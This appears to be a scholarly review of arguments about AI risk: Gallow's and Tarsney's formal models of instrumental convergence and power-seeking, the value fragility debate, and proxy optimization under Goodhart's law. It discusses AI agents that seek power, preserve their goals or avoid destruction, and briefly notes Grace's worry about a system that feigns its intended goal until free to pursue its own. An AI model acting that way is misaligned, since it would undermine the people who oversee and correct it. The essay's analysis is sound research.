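If nobody knows how training gives an agent its utility function, we can treat the agent's desires as a random draw. "Most goals favour power" then becomes "an agent with random desires would probably choose power". This is a version of the measure reading, so the result depends on what "random" means. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that random desires do little to support the instrumental convergence thesis. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines "random" differently and finds "at least an element of truth" in the thesis.

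### A draw from all possible desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are completely unknown to us. He grants, for the sake of argument, that Sia has desires and that we should treat them as a random sample unless someone designs them carefully. A desire function D gives each possible world a number for how well that world would satisfy Sia, where a world is a complete way that things could turn out. An act A gives each world W a probability P(W), and Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility:

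EU(A) = Σ D(W) × P(W)

Sia's desires count as "sampled randomly" if our probabilities for the values of D vary smoothly and meet three conditions:

- We expect every world to satisfy Sia to the same degree, μ.
- Each world's value is as likely to be a given amount above μ as the same amount below it.
- Learning the values of some worlds tells us nothing about the values of the others.

Under these conditions, Sia is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A, for any two acts with different expected consequences. This holds even if A is seizing every factory on Earth and B is baking a cake. The reason is that every desire function has a reflection around μ, in which a world worth 3 more than μ is instead worth 3 less. The reflected function is just as likely as the original and reverses the ranking of the two acts.

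Sia chooses an act only if it beats every alternative, so with random desires of this kind, no act in a one-off decision has more than a 50% chance of being chosen.

With three or more acts, some can still be more likely than others. Gallow shows this for what he calls grand-world decisions, in which worlds include so much detail that no two acts can lead to the same one. He thinks real decisions are like this. For example, an agent that loves calculating digits of π might dislike any interruption, including stopping to use humanity's atoms for something else, and a model that describes only the aftermath would leave that out.

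If every world's value also comes from the same normal distribution, Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act has a certain result and two others each spread their probability evenly over 100 worlds. The average of 100 values is usually close to μ, while a single value can be far above or below it. The act with the certain result is therefore best about 48% of the time and worst about 48% of the time, while each of the others is best about 26% of the time.

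Gallow also proves a lower bound that doesn't need normal distributions. In a grand-world decision between n acts, each act has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 25% for three acts.

### Waiting, and keeping the same desires

In a series of decisions, the same first choice can be best for most of the desires an agent might have. Suppose someone offers Sia ten prizes, one per day. Each day Sia can take that day's prize or wait, but if it reaches the last prize, it has to take it. Only one of the ten possible plans is to take the first prize, so if each plan is equally likely to be the best, there is a 90% chance that Sia waits on the first day.

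Gallow finds this bias towards keeping choices open in two types of agent. A resolute agent picks a whole plan at the start and sticks to it, so the bias comes from the number of plans that begin by waiting. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will choose later, so it compares the first prize with the best of the other nine. Both wait 90% of the time in this example, but Gallow sees no reason to expect the bias to be equally strong for both in general.

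A bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. Each round has a one in six chance of killing Sia, and if it survives, it faces the same choice again. If there are up to ten rounds, ten of the 11 possible plans begin with roulette. If Sia is equally likely to adopt each plan, it has a 91% chance of playing the first round.

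As in the Dreamland example, the majority depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If Sia cared only about whether it was alive at the end, it would take the safe option half the time.

Gallow recovers only one item on Bostrom's list, keeping the same desires. Suppose Sia can either keep its present desires and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new desires that would make it choose a. Keeping its desires lets it have whichever of two worlds it now prefers, while changing them gives it only one world, in which it has new desires and prize a. If the values of all three worlds are drawn independently from the same distribution, the best world is one of the first two with probability 2/3. The objection in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* doesn't seem to affect this result, since Sia maximizes expected utility.

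### What Gallow does not recover

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, better reasoning, better technology or more resources. Sia may not be able to predict what it would do after improving its own mind, so doing so could leave more to chance. A plan to eliminate humanity could also leave a lot to chance, because its results would depend on how people responded. A world without people might offer Sia fewer choices, since other agents tend to force it to make decisions.

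He adds that an outcome can be more likely than an alternative and still be unlikely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

Some defenders reply that a superintelligence would pursue resources because the cost of getting them would be so small. Gallow answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply depends on an assumption about Sia's desires. His answer is fair if those desires are unknown, but it applies less to costs such as delay or a risk of failure, which interfere with many different goals.

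Gallow calls the instrumental convergence thesis "mostly false" because, for most items on the list, there are decisions in which Sia is no more likely to pursue them than not. But this shows only that the thesis fails in some decisions, which Bostrom's wording allows. Gallow says he knows of no natural way to spread probabilities over decisions, so we can't infer from his results how common the exceptions are.

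### An engine on the first turn

A commenter on an online draft of the paper objected that none of Gallow's models includes an action like improving technology, which makes later actions more effective. For any two complete plans, the odds are even as to which is better. But instrumental convergence is about what the best plans have in common, and even so, nearly all of them could begin by improving technology.

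Whether they do depends on the distribution of desires. Suppose an agent on a long, straight road has ten turns. On each turn it can stay where it is or move one metre left or right. On the first turn only, it can instead build an engine, which makes every later move ten metres long.

| What the agent values | Chance that it is better off building the engine |
|---|---|
| The exact sequence of actions, with an independent value for each | 25% |
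| The final position, with an independent value for each | About 43% |
| Getting as far as possible in one direction | 100% |

In the first row, a quarter of all sequences begin with building the engine. In the second row, the agent can reach 21 positions without the engine and 19 with it, because the engine takes the agent only to every tenth metre. Of the 37 positions the agent can reach, 16 require the engine. In the third row, the engine takes the agent 90 metres instead of ten.

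The commenter suggested a model in which similar states have similar values, which is closer to the third row and seems more realistic than giving neighbouring positions unrelated values. Gallow replied that his aim was to prove results about every decision, not about one model. He also pointed out two opposing biases: investing early leads to more possible plans, but those plans leave more to chance. He didn't know which bias would be stronger in the commenter's model.

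Other readers objected to the distribution itself. Gallow said he had picked the most natural one he could think of, and asked which distribution the thesis's defenders had in mind. Anyone who claims that random desires favour power needs to answer that question.

### Tarsney's random agent

Tarsney doesn't choose a single distribution. He sets out conditions that express ignorance of an agent's goals, then looks for results that hold for every distribution that meets them. His agent moves through a decision tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. It gives each outcome a utility from 0 to 1, maximizes expected utility, and picks at random when options tie. The distribution of utility functions must be:

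- **Symmetric.** Swapping utilities between outcomes never makes an assignment more or less likely, so all members of an orbit are equally likely.
- **Regular.** Every set of utility functions with positive volume has positive probability.
- **Almost surely non-uniform.** There is zero probability that the agent values all outcomes equally, since it would then have no goals.

Unlike Gallow's conditions, these conditions don't require the utilities of different outcomes to be independent. They also don't require a model of rewards that arrive over time, which most power-seeking theorems use.

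Tarsney measures power by the lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. Suppose a group will watch a comedy, a thriller or a documentary. Every lottery over the three films is a point in a triangle, and at each corner one film is certain. An agent with no influence can reach only one point, and more power lets an agent reach a larger region.

Tarsney then defines three strengths of convergence, each of which must hold for every permitted distribution. Power is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful of two positions as the less powerful one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. These correspond to at least half, a majority and almost all. None corresponds to near-all, so a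 result that falls short of absolute convergence guarantees no more than a slim majority.

### Four ways to have more power

Each of Tarsney's first four propositions concerns a different definition of "more powerful".

| Definition | What the more powerful position offers | Guaranteed chance that a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other position offers, plus others | Above 50% |
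| Interiority | Every lottery the other position offers, with room to adjust each in every direction | 100% |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling outcomes | At least 50% |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling outcomes | Above 50% |

**Inclusion.** Suppose one position lets an agent pick the comedy or the thriller, while another also lets it pick the documentary. No agent is worse off with the extra option, and agents that like the documentary best are better off. In the general proof, the lotteries an agent can reach from a position form a convex region, one with no dents or holes, because the agent can randomize between strategies. For any lottery outside that region, some utility function ranks it above everything inside, and so do all sufficiently similar functions. Regularity gives this set of functions a positive probability,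 so the chance of choosing the more powerful position is above one half.

The probability of choosing more power may be only slightly above 50%. With 100 films instead of three, the 1% of agents whose favourite is the extra film (ignoring ties for first place) prefer a menu of all 100 to a menu of 99. The other 99% are indifferent, and half of them pick the longer menu by chance. The probability is therefore 1% plus 49.5%, or 50.5%.

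Whether "most goals favour more power" is true in this example depends on what "favour" means. The longer menu is at least as good for every goal, but it is better for only 1% of them. If it had even a tiny drawback, the chance of a random agent choosing it would fall from 50.5% to at most 1%. On the genericity reading, there is no majority either way, because the functions that gain from the extra film and those that don't both include open sets.

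**Interiority.** Suppose an agent with no influence faces a 1/3 chance of each film, while an agent with some influence can raise the chance of any film to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. The first agent's lottery is strictly inside the region the second can reach. Any agent that prefers one film to another can therefore do better with influence, by shifting a little probability from a film it likes less to one it likes more, and the same argument proves the general result.

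Only an agent that values all outcomes equally gains nothing, and Tarsney's conditions give such agents a probability of zero. Once we set them aside, every agent gains, so the claim about most goals is true on all four readings, whichever measure we choose. But interiority is a very demanding condition. It fails if an agent without the extra power can completely rule out even one outcome, because some of the agent's lotteries are then at the edge of the triangle.

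Under **permuted inclusion**, one position counts as more powerful than another if its lotteries include a copy of the other's with the outcomes relabelled. Suppose going up gives probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 to the comedy, thriller and documentary. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries, with probabilities, in the same order, of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the comedy and the thriller turns the lottery from going up into the first of these two, so going down gives more power.

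By symmetry, an agent is as likely to prefer the original as the relabelled copy, and adding lotteries to choose from can't make an option worse. The agent therefore has at least a 50% chance of choosing the option that gives more power, but the argument doesn't guarantee a higher chance. In the film example, both routes give the documentary a 1/6 chance, so agents go up if they prefer the comedy to the thriller and down if they prefer the thriller. Each choice has a chance of exactly 50%, even though going down gives more power.

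**Permuted interiority.** Suppose one position gives the comedy a 60% chance and the other two films 20% each. Another gives the thriller a 60% chance and the other two 20% each, and also lets the agent move one percentage point from any film to any other. An agent that strongly prefers the comedy to the thriller chooses the first position. An agent that only slightly prefers the comedy gains more from adjusting the odds than from the comedy's higher starting chance, so it chooses the second. If utilities are independent and uniform, an agent chooses the second position about 50.8% of the time.

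Tarsney's proof works the same way. An agent is equally likely to prefer either of two relabelled copies, but the option to adjust one of them leads some nearly indifferent agents to switch to it. Regularity gives those agents a positive probability.

### Does an idle agent count as a missing one?

Gallow warns that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. If power is the ability to pursue your ends without sacrificing anything, it is useful only in the sense that birthday candles that require no sacrifice are. Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary, but argues that they still matter because they imply that agents may give something up for power. When interiority holds, every agent with a goal will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get the better position.

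The results also support some of the specific items on Bostrom's list. After an agent is destroyed, only one lottery over outcomes remains. If the agent could produce the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, survival gives it at least as much power, and usually more. An agent given free information can still act as it would have without it, so the information never takes away a lottery. Tarsney thinks extra money or computing power could also satisfy interiority, but says this requires more idealization, because the resource would have to help with every possible end.

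Tarsney can derive a tendency toward survival, and Gallow can't, because they describe outcomes differently. In a grand-world decision, a world where Sia exists but does nothing is different from one where Sia is gone, and Sia may prefer either. No two options share an outcome, so neither inclusion nor interiority can hold between them. Permuted interiority can't hold either, because it requires being able to adjust the probability of every outcome. Permuted inclusion can still hold, but it guarantees only a 50% chance.

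Like the reply to the Dreamland objection, the argument for survival therefore relies on an assumption about agents' goals. It assumes that agents don't care, for its own sake, whether they exist. Tarsney raises a similar issue about agents that dislike seeking power. If this dislike can be arbitrarily strong, no goal is absolutely convergent. He suggests that the weaker forms of convergence might still hold, because an agent we know nothing about is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it.

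### Easily pleased or hard to please

Many pairs of positions aren't ranked by any of the four definitions. Tarsney's fifth proposition shows that no definition can rank every pair and still predict what random agents will choose.

With three outcomes, his proof compares these two options:

- **Remove.** The agent eliminates one outcome of its choice, and the other two have a probability of 1/2 each.
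- **Boost.** The agent raises one outcome to a probability of 3/5, and the other two have a probability of 1/5 each.

An easily pleased agent gives a utility of 1 to two of the three outcomes, and a hard-to-please agent gives it to only one. Both give the rest a utility of 0.

| Agent | Expected utility of Remove | Expected utility of Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Easily pleased | 1 | 4/5 |
| Hard to please | 1/2 | 3/5 |

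The easily pleased agent chooses Remove because it only has to avoid one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent chooses Boost because it wants the best chance of one good outcome.

Suppose we know that an agent is easily pleased, but have no idea which outcome it dislikes. Our distribution over utility functions is then symmetric but not regular, because it rules out every other utility function. To make it regular, we can put 99% of the probability on functions very close to those of easily pleased agents and spread the other 1% over the whole space. The agent then chooses Remove at least 99% of the time. If we do the same with hard-to-please agents, the agent chooses Boost at least 99% of the time. Both distributions meet all of Tarsney's conditions for ignorance, so however a definition of power ranks the two options, even equally, it will conflict with at least one of the distributions.

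The choice depends on the middle outcome. If the best outcome has a utility of 1, the worst 0 and the middle one m, Remove is better when

(1 + m)/2 > 3/5 + m/5,

which means when m is above 1/3. If the three utilities are independent and uniform, and we rescale them in this way, m is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A random agent then chooses Remove two thirds of the time.

Counting within orbits doesn't show which option most agents prefer, because rearranging the utilities changes which outcome an agent removes or boosts but not which option it prefers. In every orbit without an exact tie, all the agents therefore prefer the same option, which is Remove in some orbits and Boost in others. On the genericity reading, neither preference is generic, since small changes to m usually leave the choice the same.

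A numerical score for power doesn't help either. Tarsney considers a score that averages, over every set of outcomes, the highest probability the agent could give that set. Remove scores about 0.69 and Boost 0.65, but hard-to-please agents still choose Boost. He concludes that a definition of power that ignores where a class of agents gets its utility functions will either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict choices.

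### When nearly everything is within reach

Tarsney expects his positive results to be more useful for agents that could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In the film example, such an agent can reach the whole triangle, which contains every other region. No agent that maximizes expected utility would prefer a smaller region, though it may be indifferent if the smaller region already lets it guarantee its favourite outcome.

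Real agents are very unlikely to have absolute power, but near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly. For example, suppose an agent can give any one of three outcomes a 99% chance and the other two 0.5% each. Every agent with a goal prefers this to Boost. It is also better than Remove unless m is above about 0.99, so with independent uniform utilities, a random agent chooses near-absolute power over Remove about 99% of the time.

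Even this result depends on the distribution. An easily pleased agent gets an expected utility of 0.995 from near-absolute power and 1 from Remove, so it still chooses Remove. As Tarsney says, near-absolute power tempts most agents unless their prospects without it are very good or they would have to give up too much to seek it.

Suppose an agent that tries to gain absolute power gets its best outcome, with a utility of 1, if it succeeds and its worst, with a utility of 0, if it fails. An agent whose present position is worth 0.99 will try only if the risk of failure is below 1%, while one whose position is worth 0.1 will accept a risk of up to 90%. In a world of many powerful agents, failure may be likely, and even success may mean giving up other things, such as a quiet private life. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may then be of relatively little use for predicting what agents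 will do.

Near-absolute power is closer to what Thorstad says the argument for existential risk needs, but an agent can have it without taking power from anyone else. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends is ordering pizza, and each would go along with any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the order. An agent that seeks power has to take some from others only when they want different things and won't give way.

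Most of Tarsney's results don't quantify how much more likely an agent is to choose power. He thinks the exact figure is partly beside the point, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power "would be more than enough to worry about". This is reasonable, since people take precautions against much smaller risks. But Gallow asks whether catastrophe is the "default outcome", which seems to require a chance of more than 50%, so a 50% chance could be alarming without supporting that conclusion.

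But, as the example with 100 films shows, a 50% chance of choosing power when it requires no sacrifice doesn't imply a 50% chance of seeking it when it does. Tarsney says the most interesting figure would be the chance that an agent seeks power when it will probably fail and failure would leave it much worse off. Calculating that requires a well-motivated distribution of utility functions, and he offers no argument that the goals of real AI agents will be close to random.

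## Value fragility: do some near-miss goals lose almost everything, or nearly all of them?

Developers try to give AI systems goals that people value. If they fail, a system may still have a near-miss goal, one close to human values but not the same. According to the value fragility thesis, a powerful AI system with a near-miss goal would create a future that people would consider nearly worthless.

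The thesis comes from Yudkowsky, who argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human values reliably and in detail. He would be happy with a galactic civilization of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. But he thinks such a civilization would not arise by accident, because valuable things appear only when someone who values them works to create them.

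His best-known example is boredom. A mind that had almost all of our values, but no desire to avoid repetition, might work out the best possible experience and then replay it until the end of time.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect an AI system to develop boredom on its own. Any agent has some reason to try new things, since it may find something better. But someone who will eat in the same town forever needs to try only a limited number of restaurants before going back to the best one every night. He thinks people keep wanting novelty because evolution turned a useful habit of exploring into a desire for new things for their own sake.

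Yudkowsky gives two more examples. A mind that valued the feelings of discovery, love and friendship but not the things themselves could give itself those feelings and do nothing else. An agent that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy, though he says he doesn't know whether such an agent is possible.

### More than one blow, or nearly every blow

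Yudkowsky writes that "not every single blow" would shatter all value, but that more than one would. He therefore claims only that some blows would do so, and his examples establish this for anyone who shares his judgement of them.

Other sentences in the essay make stronger claims. He writes that without the inheritance he describes, the future will be dull "with very high probability", and that "the vast majority of possible expected utility maximizers" would settle into repetition. But these claims cover every goal that doesn't derive from human values, and most of those goals may be far from them. Even if nearly all possible maximizers would fill the universe with something like paperclips, we wouldn't know what a maximizer with almost the right goal would do.

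Some early readers also asked how Yudkowsky was measuring the majority. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, a thread of comments on the essay, one reader asked him to specify an ordering of the possible utility functions, and thought the claim might well hold if the shortest came first. Another argued that any count of a "vast majority" of evolved minds should give far more weight to mutations that win out than to those that go extinct. A defender compared expecting a good future by default to expecting a random lottery ticket to win, because of the "big space, small target, poor aim". Of these three factors, aim matters most for near-miss goals.

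Later summaries often turn the claim that some near-miss goals lose almost everything into the claim that nearly all of them do. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) criticizes an argument with the premise that an AI system with similar values "will generally create a future of virtually no value". The weaker claim is enough to show developers that getting close doesn't guarantee a good outcome. Predicting that a slightly misaligned system would probably ruin the future requires the stronger claim, or evidence that training tends to produce the disastrous near misses.

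Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the top three qualities whose loss would eliminate most of the future's expected value. He adds that if an alien species had evolved only these, we might even want to be friends with it. Those aliens could differ from us in many other ways, which suggests that many differences in values are not disastrous.

### Four goods

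The following example is only an illustration, and real human values are surely more complicated. Suppose the value of a future depends on the amounts of four goods, x₁ to x₄:

V = x₁^0.5 × x₂^0.3 × x₃^0.15 × x₄^0.05

Because the goods are multiplied together, a future that has none of one good is worthless, however much it has of the others. An optimizer has one unit of resources to divide among the goods. If it has the true weights, it does best by giving each good a share equal to its weight, so half goes to the first good and a twentieth to the fourth. An optimizer with slightly wrong weights sets its shares by those weights.

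If the true weights are p₁ to p₄ and the optimizer's weights are w₁ to w₄, it keeps this fraction of the best possible value:

exp(−KL), where KL = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ/wᵢ)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of proportions is from another. A simpler measure is the sum of the absolute differences between the weights.

| Error | Weights | Summed difference | Value kept |
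|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, 0.3, 0.15, 0.05 | 0 | 100% |
| Every weight shifts a little | 0.45, 0.33, 0.16, 0.06 | 0.10 | About 99.5% |
| Fourth weight falls to 0.001 | 0.526, 0.315, 0.158, 0.001 | About 0.10 | About 86% |
| Fourth good deleted | 0.526, 0.316, 0.158, 0 | 0.10 | 0% |

Deleting the fourth good loses all of the value, while shifting every weight a little loses almost none, even though the two errors are equally large by the simpler measure. So the existential claim is true in this example.

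The claim that nearly all near-miss goals lose almost everything is false if we go by volume. Suppose every set of weights within a summed difference of 0.10 from the true ones is equally likely. More than 99% of them keep at least 90% of the value, and fewer than one in ten million lose half of it. To lose half, the fourth weight has to fall from 0.05 to about 0.00000002. The weights that lose everything have zero volume and form a nowhere dense set, so most near misses keep some value on both the measure reading and the genericity reading. On the cardinality reading there is no majority, because there are as many near misses without the fourth good as with it.

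But a training method might make deletion much more common than its volume suggests. If the method deletes one of the goods in 10% of runs and shifts the weights slightly in the rest, 10% of runs end in disaster. If its only mistake is deleting a good, every near miss it produces is worthless. The volume figures are a good guide only if training errors behave like small random shifts.

The example also depends on multiplying the goods. If value were a weighted sum instead, the best plan would put everything into the first good, so deleting the fourth would lose no value. Deleting the first would shift everything to the second and keep 60% of the value.

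The number of goods matters too. With four goods, every set of weights within 0.05 of the true ones keeps at least 98.8% of the value, so a developer who could guarantee that much accuracy would be safe. With 1,000 equally important goods, a set of weights could leave one out entirely and still be within 0.002 of the true ones. If human values have many essential parts, a goal could be very close to the right one and still be disastrous.

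In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith quotes a remark by Yudkowsky that comes closer to a claim about nearly all near misses. Yudkowsky considers an exact, 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, and says that if you begin to mutate it, the value an AI system creates by following it "falls off rapidly".

A description of fixed length has a finite number of possible one-bit errors, so we can count them in a small case. Suppose a file stores each of the four weights as a 16-digit binary fraction, and the optimizer rescales the weights to add up to 1 when it reads them. Of the 64 possible one-bit errors, one deletes the first good and loses everything, six lose between 10% and 26% of the value, and the other 57 lose less than 10%. In a compressed file, though, a single wrong bit might garble all four weights. The result depends on how the description encodes the values, and it isn't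 clear that a neural network's errors resemble those in either kind of file.

### Faces without noses

Grace objects to the thesis on similar grounds. She says Yudkowsky's examples show what happens when a component of value goes to zero, which implies little about smaller changes. By the same standard, human faces are fragile, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a typical human face. But programs that learn to generate faces from photographs don't leave out noses, and hardly any of the faces she has seen on a website of computer-generated portraits looked badly wrong.

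A person who writes down human values from memory might leave out boredom, much as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. Grace guesses that writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009. She thinks people remembered the conclusion that value is fragile and didn't reconsider it when deep learning made it possible to learn such things from examples.

She writes d for the distance between human values and the values an AI system learns. Since a system trains on a finite number of examples, d won't be zero, but it should shrink with more data. People also learn many of their values from examples, so d might be about as large as the differences between people's values. Her main worry is a system that pretends to have the intended goal until it is free to pursue its own. The system's own goal could be almost anything, so it needn't be a near miss.

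Grace also denies that d has to be zero. People would probably still disagree after any amount of reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Human values therefore cover a region rather than a single point. If an AI system's values fall within this region, she argues, a future determined by them should be no worse for you on average than one determined by another person's values. She can't think of a slight difference that would be catastrophic. An AI system might have a slightly different concept of justice, or care a little more about satisfaction relative to joy, but in the four-goods example these would be small shifts in weight.

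A defender of fragility can answer that generating a face differs from pursuing a goal. The generator has to produce typical faces, but a system that maximizes a learned score looks for whatever outcome scores highest, which may be unlike anything in its training data. For example, the image that a face detector rates as most face-like might not look like a face.

This disagreement is partly about what "close" means. Suppose a system's learned score for every outcome is within ε of the true score. The outcome it picks is then at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the system can overrate its choice and underrate the best outcome by at most ε each. If ε is small, Grace is right that small errors are harmless.

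Training can't cover every outcome, however. Suppose a learned score is exactly right for 999,999 outcomes but ranks one worthless outcome above them all, perhaps because that outcome looked excellent to the people whose ratings the system learned from. A test on 10,000 random outcomes would have only a 1% chance of including the worthless one, but a maximizer would pick it every time. The goal is a near miss if we measure the average error over outcomes, but not if we measure the largest error.

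Grace can reply that the system doesn't have to be a maximizer. Exact utility maximization is computationally intractable, so every real system falls short of it. She thinks a system could tidy a house or run a social media account by following learned responses, without searching for strange new ways to raise a score. Fragility would give developers a reason to prefer such systems. If strong maximizers with slightly wrong goals do terrible things, weaker versions should cause smaller unpleasant surprises, which customers won't want to pay for. She accepts that developers also have incentives to build stronger maximizers, since a system that handles strategy without supervision saves its users work.

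### Extreme optimization

Carlsmith agrees that Yudkowsky's examples involve very specific changes, so he looks for a general argument. The closest he has found is extremal Goodhart, a variant of Goodhart's law (roughly, that a good measure stops being good once people optimize for it).

Suppose a slightly wrong utility function agrees fairly well with the true one over familiar options. An extremely powerful optimizer searches a much larger set of options, where the agreement may not hold. If the two functions are unrelated in that larger set, the outcome that scores highest on the wrong one will on average be no better than an outcome picked at random. Most people would consider a random arrangement of the universe's matter worthless.

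For example, suppose the wrong function agrees with the true one on 1,000 familiar options but is unrelated to it on a million unfamiliar ones. If scores have the same distribution in both groups, the option that scores highest on the wrong function will be unfamiliar 99.9% of the time, and its true value will, on average, be no better than that of a random unfamiliar option.

The result is very different if some agreement remains. If both scores follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.5 over the million unfamiliar options, the winner's true value will be about 2.4 standard deviations above average. That is better than about 99% of the options but still far below the best one, which is nearly five above. Carlsmith says the argument isn't airtight, and that anyone who relies on it needs to say much more about when and why the agreement breaks down.

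Extra power makes a goal more fragile only if it adds options on which the two goals disagree more. In the four-goods example, an optimizer with a million times the resources still keeps exactly the same fraction of the best possible value.

The argument also assumes that something will optimize the future to an extreme degree. One commenter in the 2009 thread accepted that relentlessly optimizing an imprecise goal would probably lead to a dull universe, but thought this could happen only if a single agent gained and kept an overwhelming advantage over everything else.

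Carlsmith's other concern is that the argument puts no lower limit on how different two sets of values must be for it to apply. If it works against AI systems, it may work against people too. Some of his friends would be content with endless repetitions of the same bliss, or with pleasant experiences that have no connection to reality. Yudkowsky considers both futures worthless. Utilitarians who agree that only pleasure matters might still want to fill the universe with slightly different kinds of it. Someone who took the argument to its limit would not trust anyone else with the future, or even their own later self, whose values might change a little after reading a book.

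Carlsmith doesn't hold this view. He thinks the ideal futures of a great many people would be far better than paperclips. Defenders of fragility often suppose that people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough, but he calls this a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. People do have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, which AI systems lack, but nobody has yet shown that these similarities are enough to make their values converge.

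This also challenges Grace's argument. She treats the differences between people as an acceptable margin of error, but if nearly all near misses are disastrous, a future that another person chose might also be nearly worthless to you. Grace anticipates this and replies that you should then worry about more general problems than AI. That is a fair reply to someone who thinks AI systems are a special danger, but it doesn't show that differences as large as those between people are safe.

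The comparison with people can also count against fragility. If people with different values could each use extremely powerful technology to create a future that the others would like, then value can survive differences at least that large. Nobody can test this, and we have only lived under one another's decisions in a world where everyone's power is limited.

### A narrow target and a good aim

MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar conclusion without assuming an AI takeover. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay for the research organization Forethought, they argue that unless people make serious, coordinated efforts to bring about the best outcomes, only a narrow range of likely futures would be "mostly great", meaning that they would achieve most of the possible value.

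The sequel, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), warns against concluding that a mostly great future is very unlikely. A ship can reach a small and distant island if its navigation is good enough. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. Hardly any genomes code for working wings, yet natural selection has produced flying animals several times.

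Suppose the value of the future depends on 20 yes-or-no moral questions, and a single wrong answer loses most of it. Only one of about a million combinations of answers is right, so a society that guesses will find it about one time in a million. A society with an independent 90% chance of getting each question right will find that same combination 12% of the time, and one with a 99% chance will find it 82% of the time.

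MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that people's moral views will converge closely enough to hit the target. People now agree about health and wealth because these are useful for many purposes. With more advanced technology, people could pursue much more specific aims. A life designed for maximum pleasure might become a uniform state of bliss with few preferences, which wouldn't appeal to someone who thinks a good life consists in satisfying preferences.

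They picture moral reflection as a partly random walk from a shared starting point. Two people who have walked only ten metres must still be near each other, but that is no reason to expect them to be close after 100 miles. If their headings differ by one degree, they will be about 17 centimetres apart after ten metres and 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles.

Two people who become classical utilitarians, and so want the greatest total happiness, would still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. MacAskill and Moorhouse call these questions "free parameters". If there are no objective moral facts, they see little reason to expect people to settle on the same answers. If there are such facts, the correct view may be so alien that people won't want to act on it.

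These disagreements could be like either kind of error in the four-goods example. Two people who value the same experiences but weigh them a little differently would each lose little under the other's plan. If each thinks the other's favourite experience is worthless, each would lose everything under the other's plan. Exact agreement is unlikely with so many free parameters, but we also need to know how much value each disagreement would lose.

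MacAskill and Moorhouse think the most likely route to a mostly great future is compromise between people who disagree. In one of their examples, most people have fairly ordinary moral views, while a smaller group wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes every other galaxy within reach, both groups get nearly everything they want. This works because one galaxy is enough for the majority. If both groups wanted as many galaxies as possible and saw no value in what the other did with them, an even split would give each only half of what it wanted. According to Forethought, the prospects for trade also depend on how heavily bad things weigh against good ones, and threats are a further problem.

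These arguments have changed MacAskill's estimate of how good the future will be if humanity survives. He used to think its expected value was less than 1% of what it could be, and now says 5–10%. These figures are not probabilities of success, because an expected value of 5% could mean a 5% chance of a perfect future and a 95% chance of a worthless one, or a future that is certain to be 5% as good as a perfect one.

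Compromise could also make a disastrous near miss much less harmful. Suppose an AI system leaves out the fourth good but controls only 99% of the resources, and people spend the remaining 1% on that good. The future then keeps about 96% of the best possible value, instead of none. If people had only 0.1% of the resources, the future would keep about 86% of that value.

Yudkowsky could reply that a system powerful enough to take everything might leave nothing for anyone else. Boredom and consciousness also differ from the goods in this example because they are features of how minds live. People with 1% of the resources could live varied and conscious lives, but they couldn't add variety or consciousness to what the system did with the other 99%.

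## Proxy goals under strong optimization

Developers often give a system a goal that they know is slightly wrong, because they can't measure what they want. The people who run a video site may want viewers to be glad of the time they spend there, but they count clicks instead. Clicks are a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers optimize in place of their true objective.

The usual warning about proxies is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes his original version, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it".

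In arguments about AI, this becomes the claim that most proxies fail when a strong optimizer pursues them. The word "most" applies to proxies, but the claim also depends on which policies are open to the agent and how hard it optimizes. Even if every proxy ranks some pair of policies wrongly, agents might never encounter those pairs. And a proxy that is a good guide for choosing among ten options can be a bad one when there are a million.

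The word "fail" is just as vague. Suppose a school rewards exam marks. Once its pupils know the subject, more coaching may raise their marks without teaching them anything, or it may take up time they would have spent reading. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the useless case weak Goodhart and the harmful case strong Goodhart. An argument that AI systems will cause disasters depends on the harmful case, and on the harm being large.

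### The attribute left out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study proxies that omit something people care about. In their model, the world has several attributes, and people's utility increases with each of them, but limited resources prevent all the attributes from being high at once. The proxy increases with some attributes and ignores the rest. Their theorem covers every proxy of this kind.

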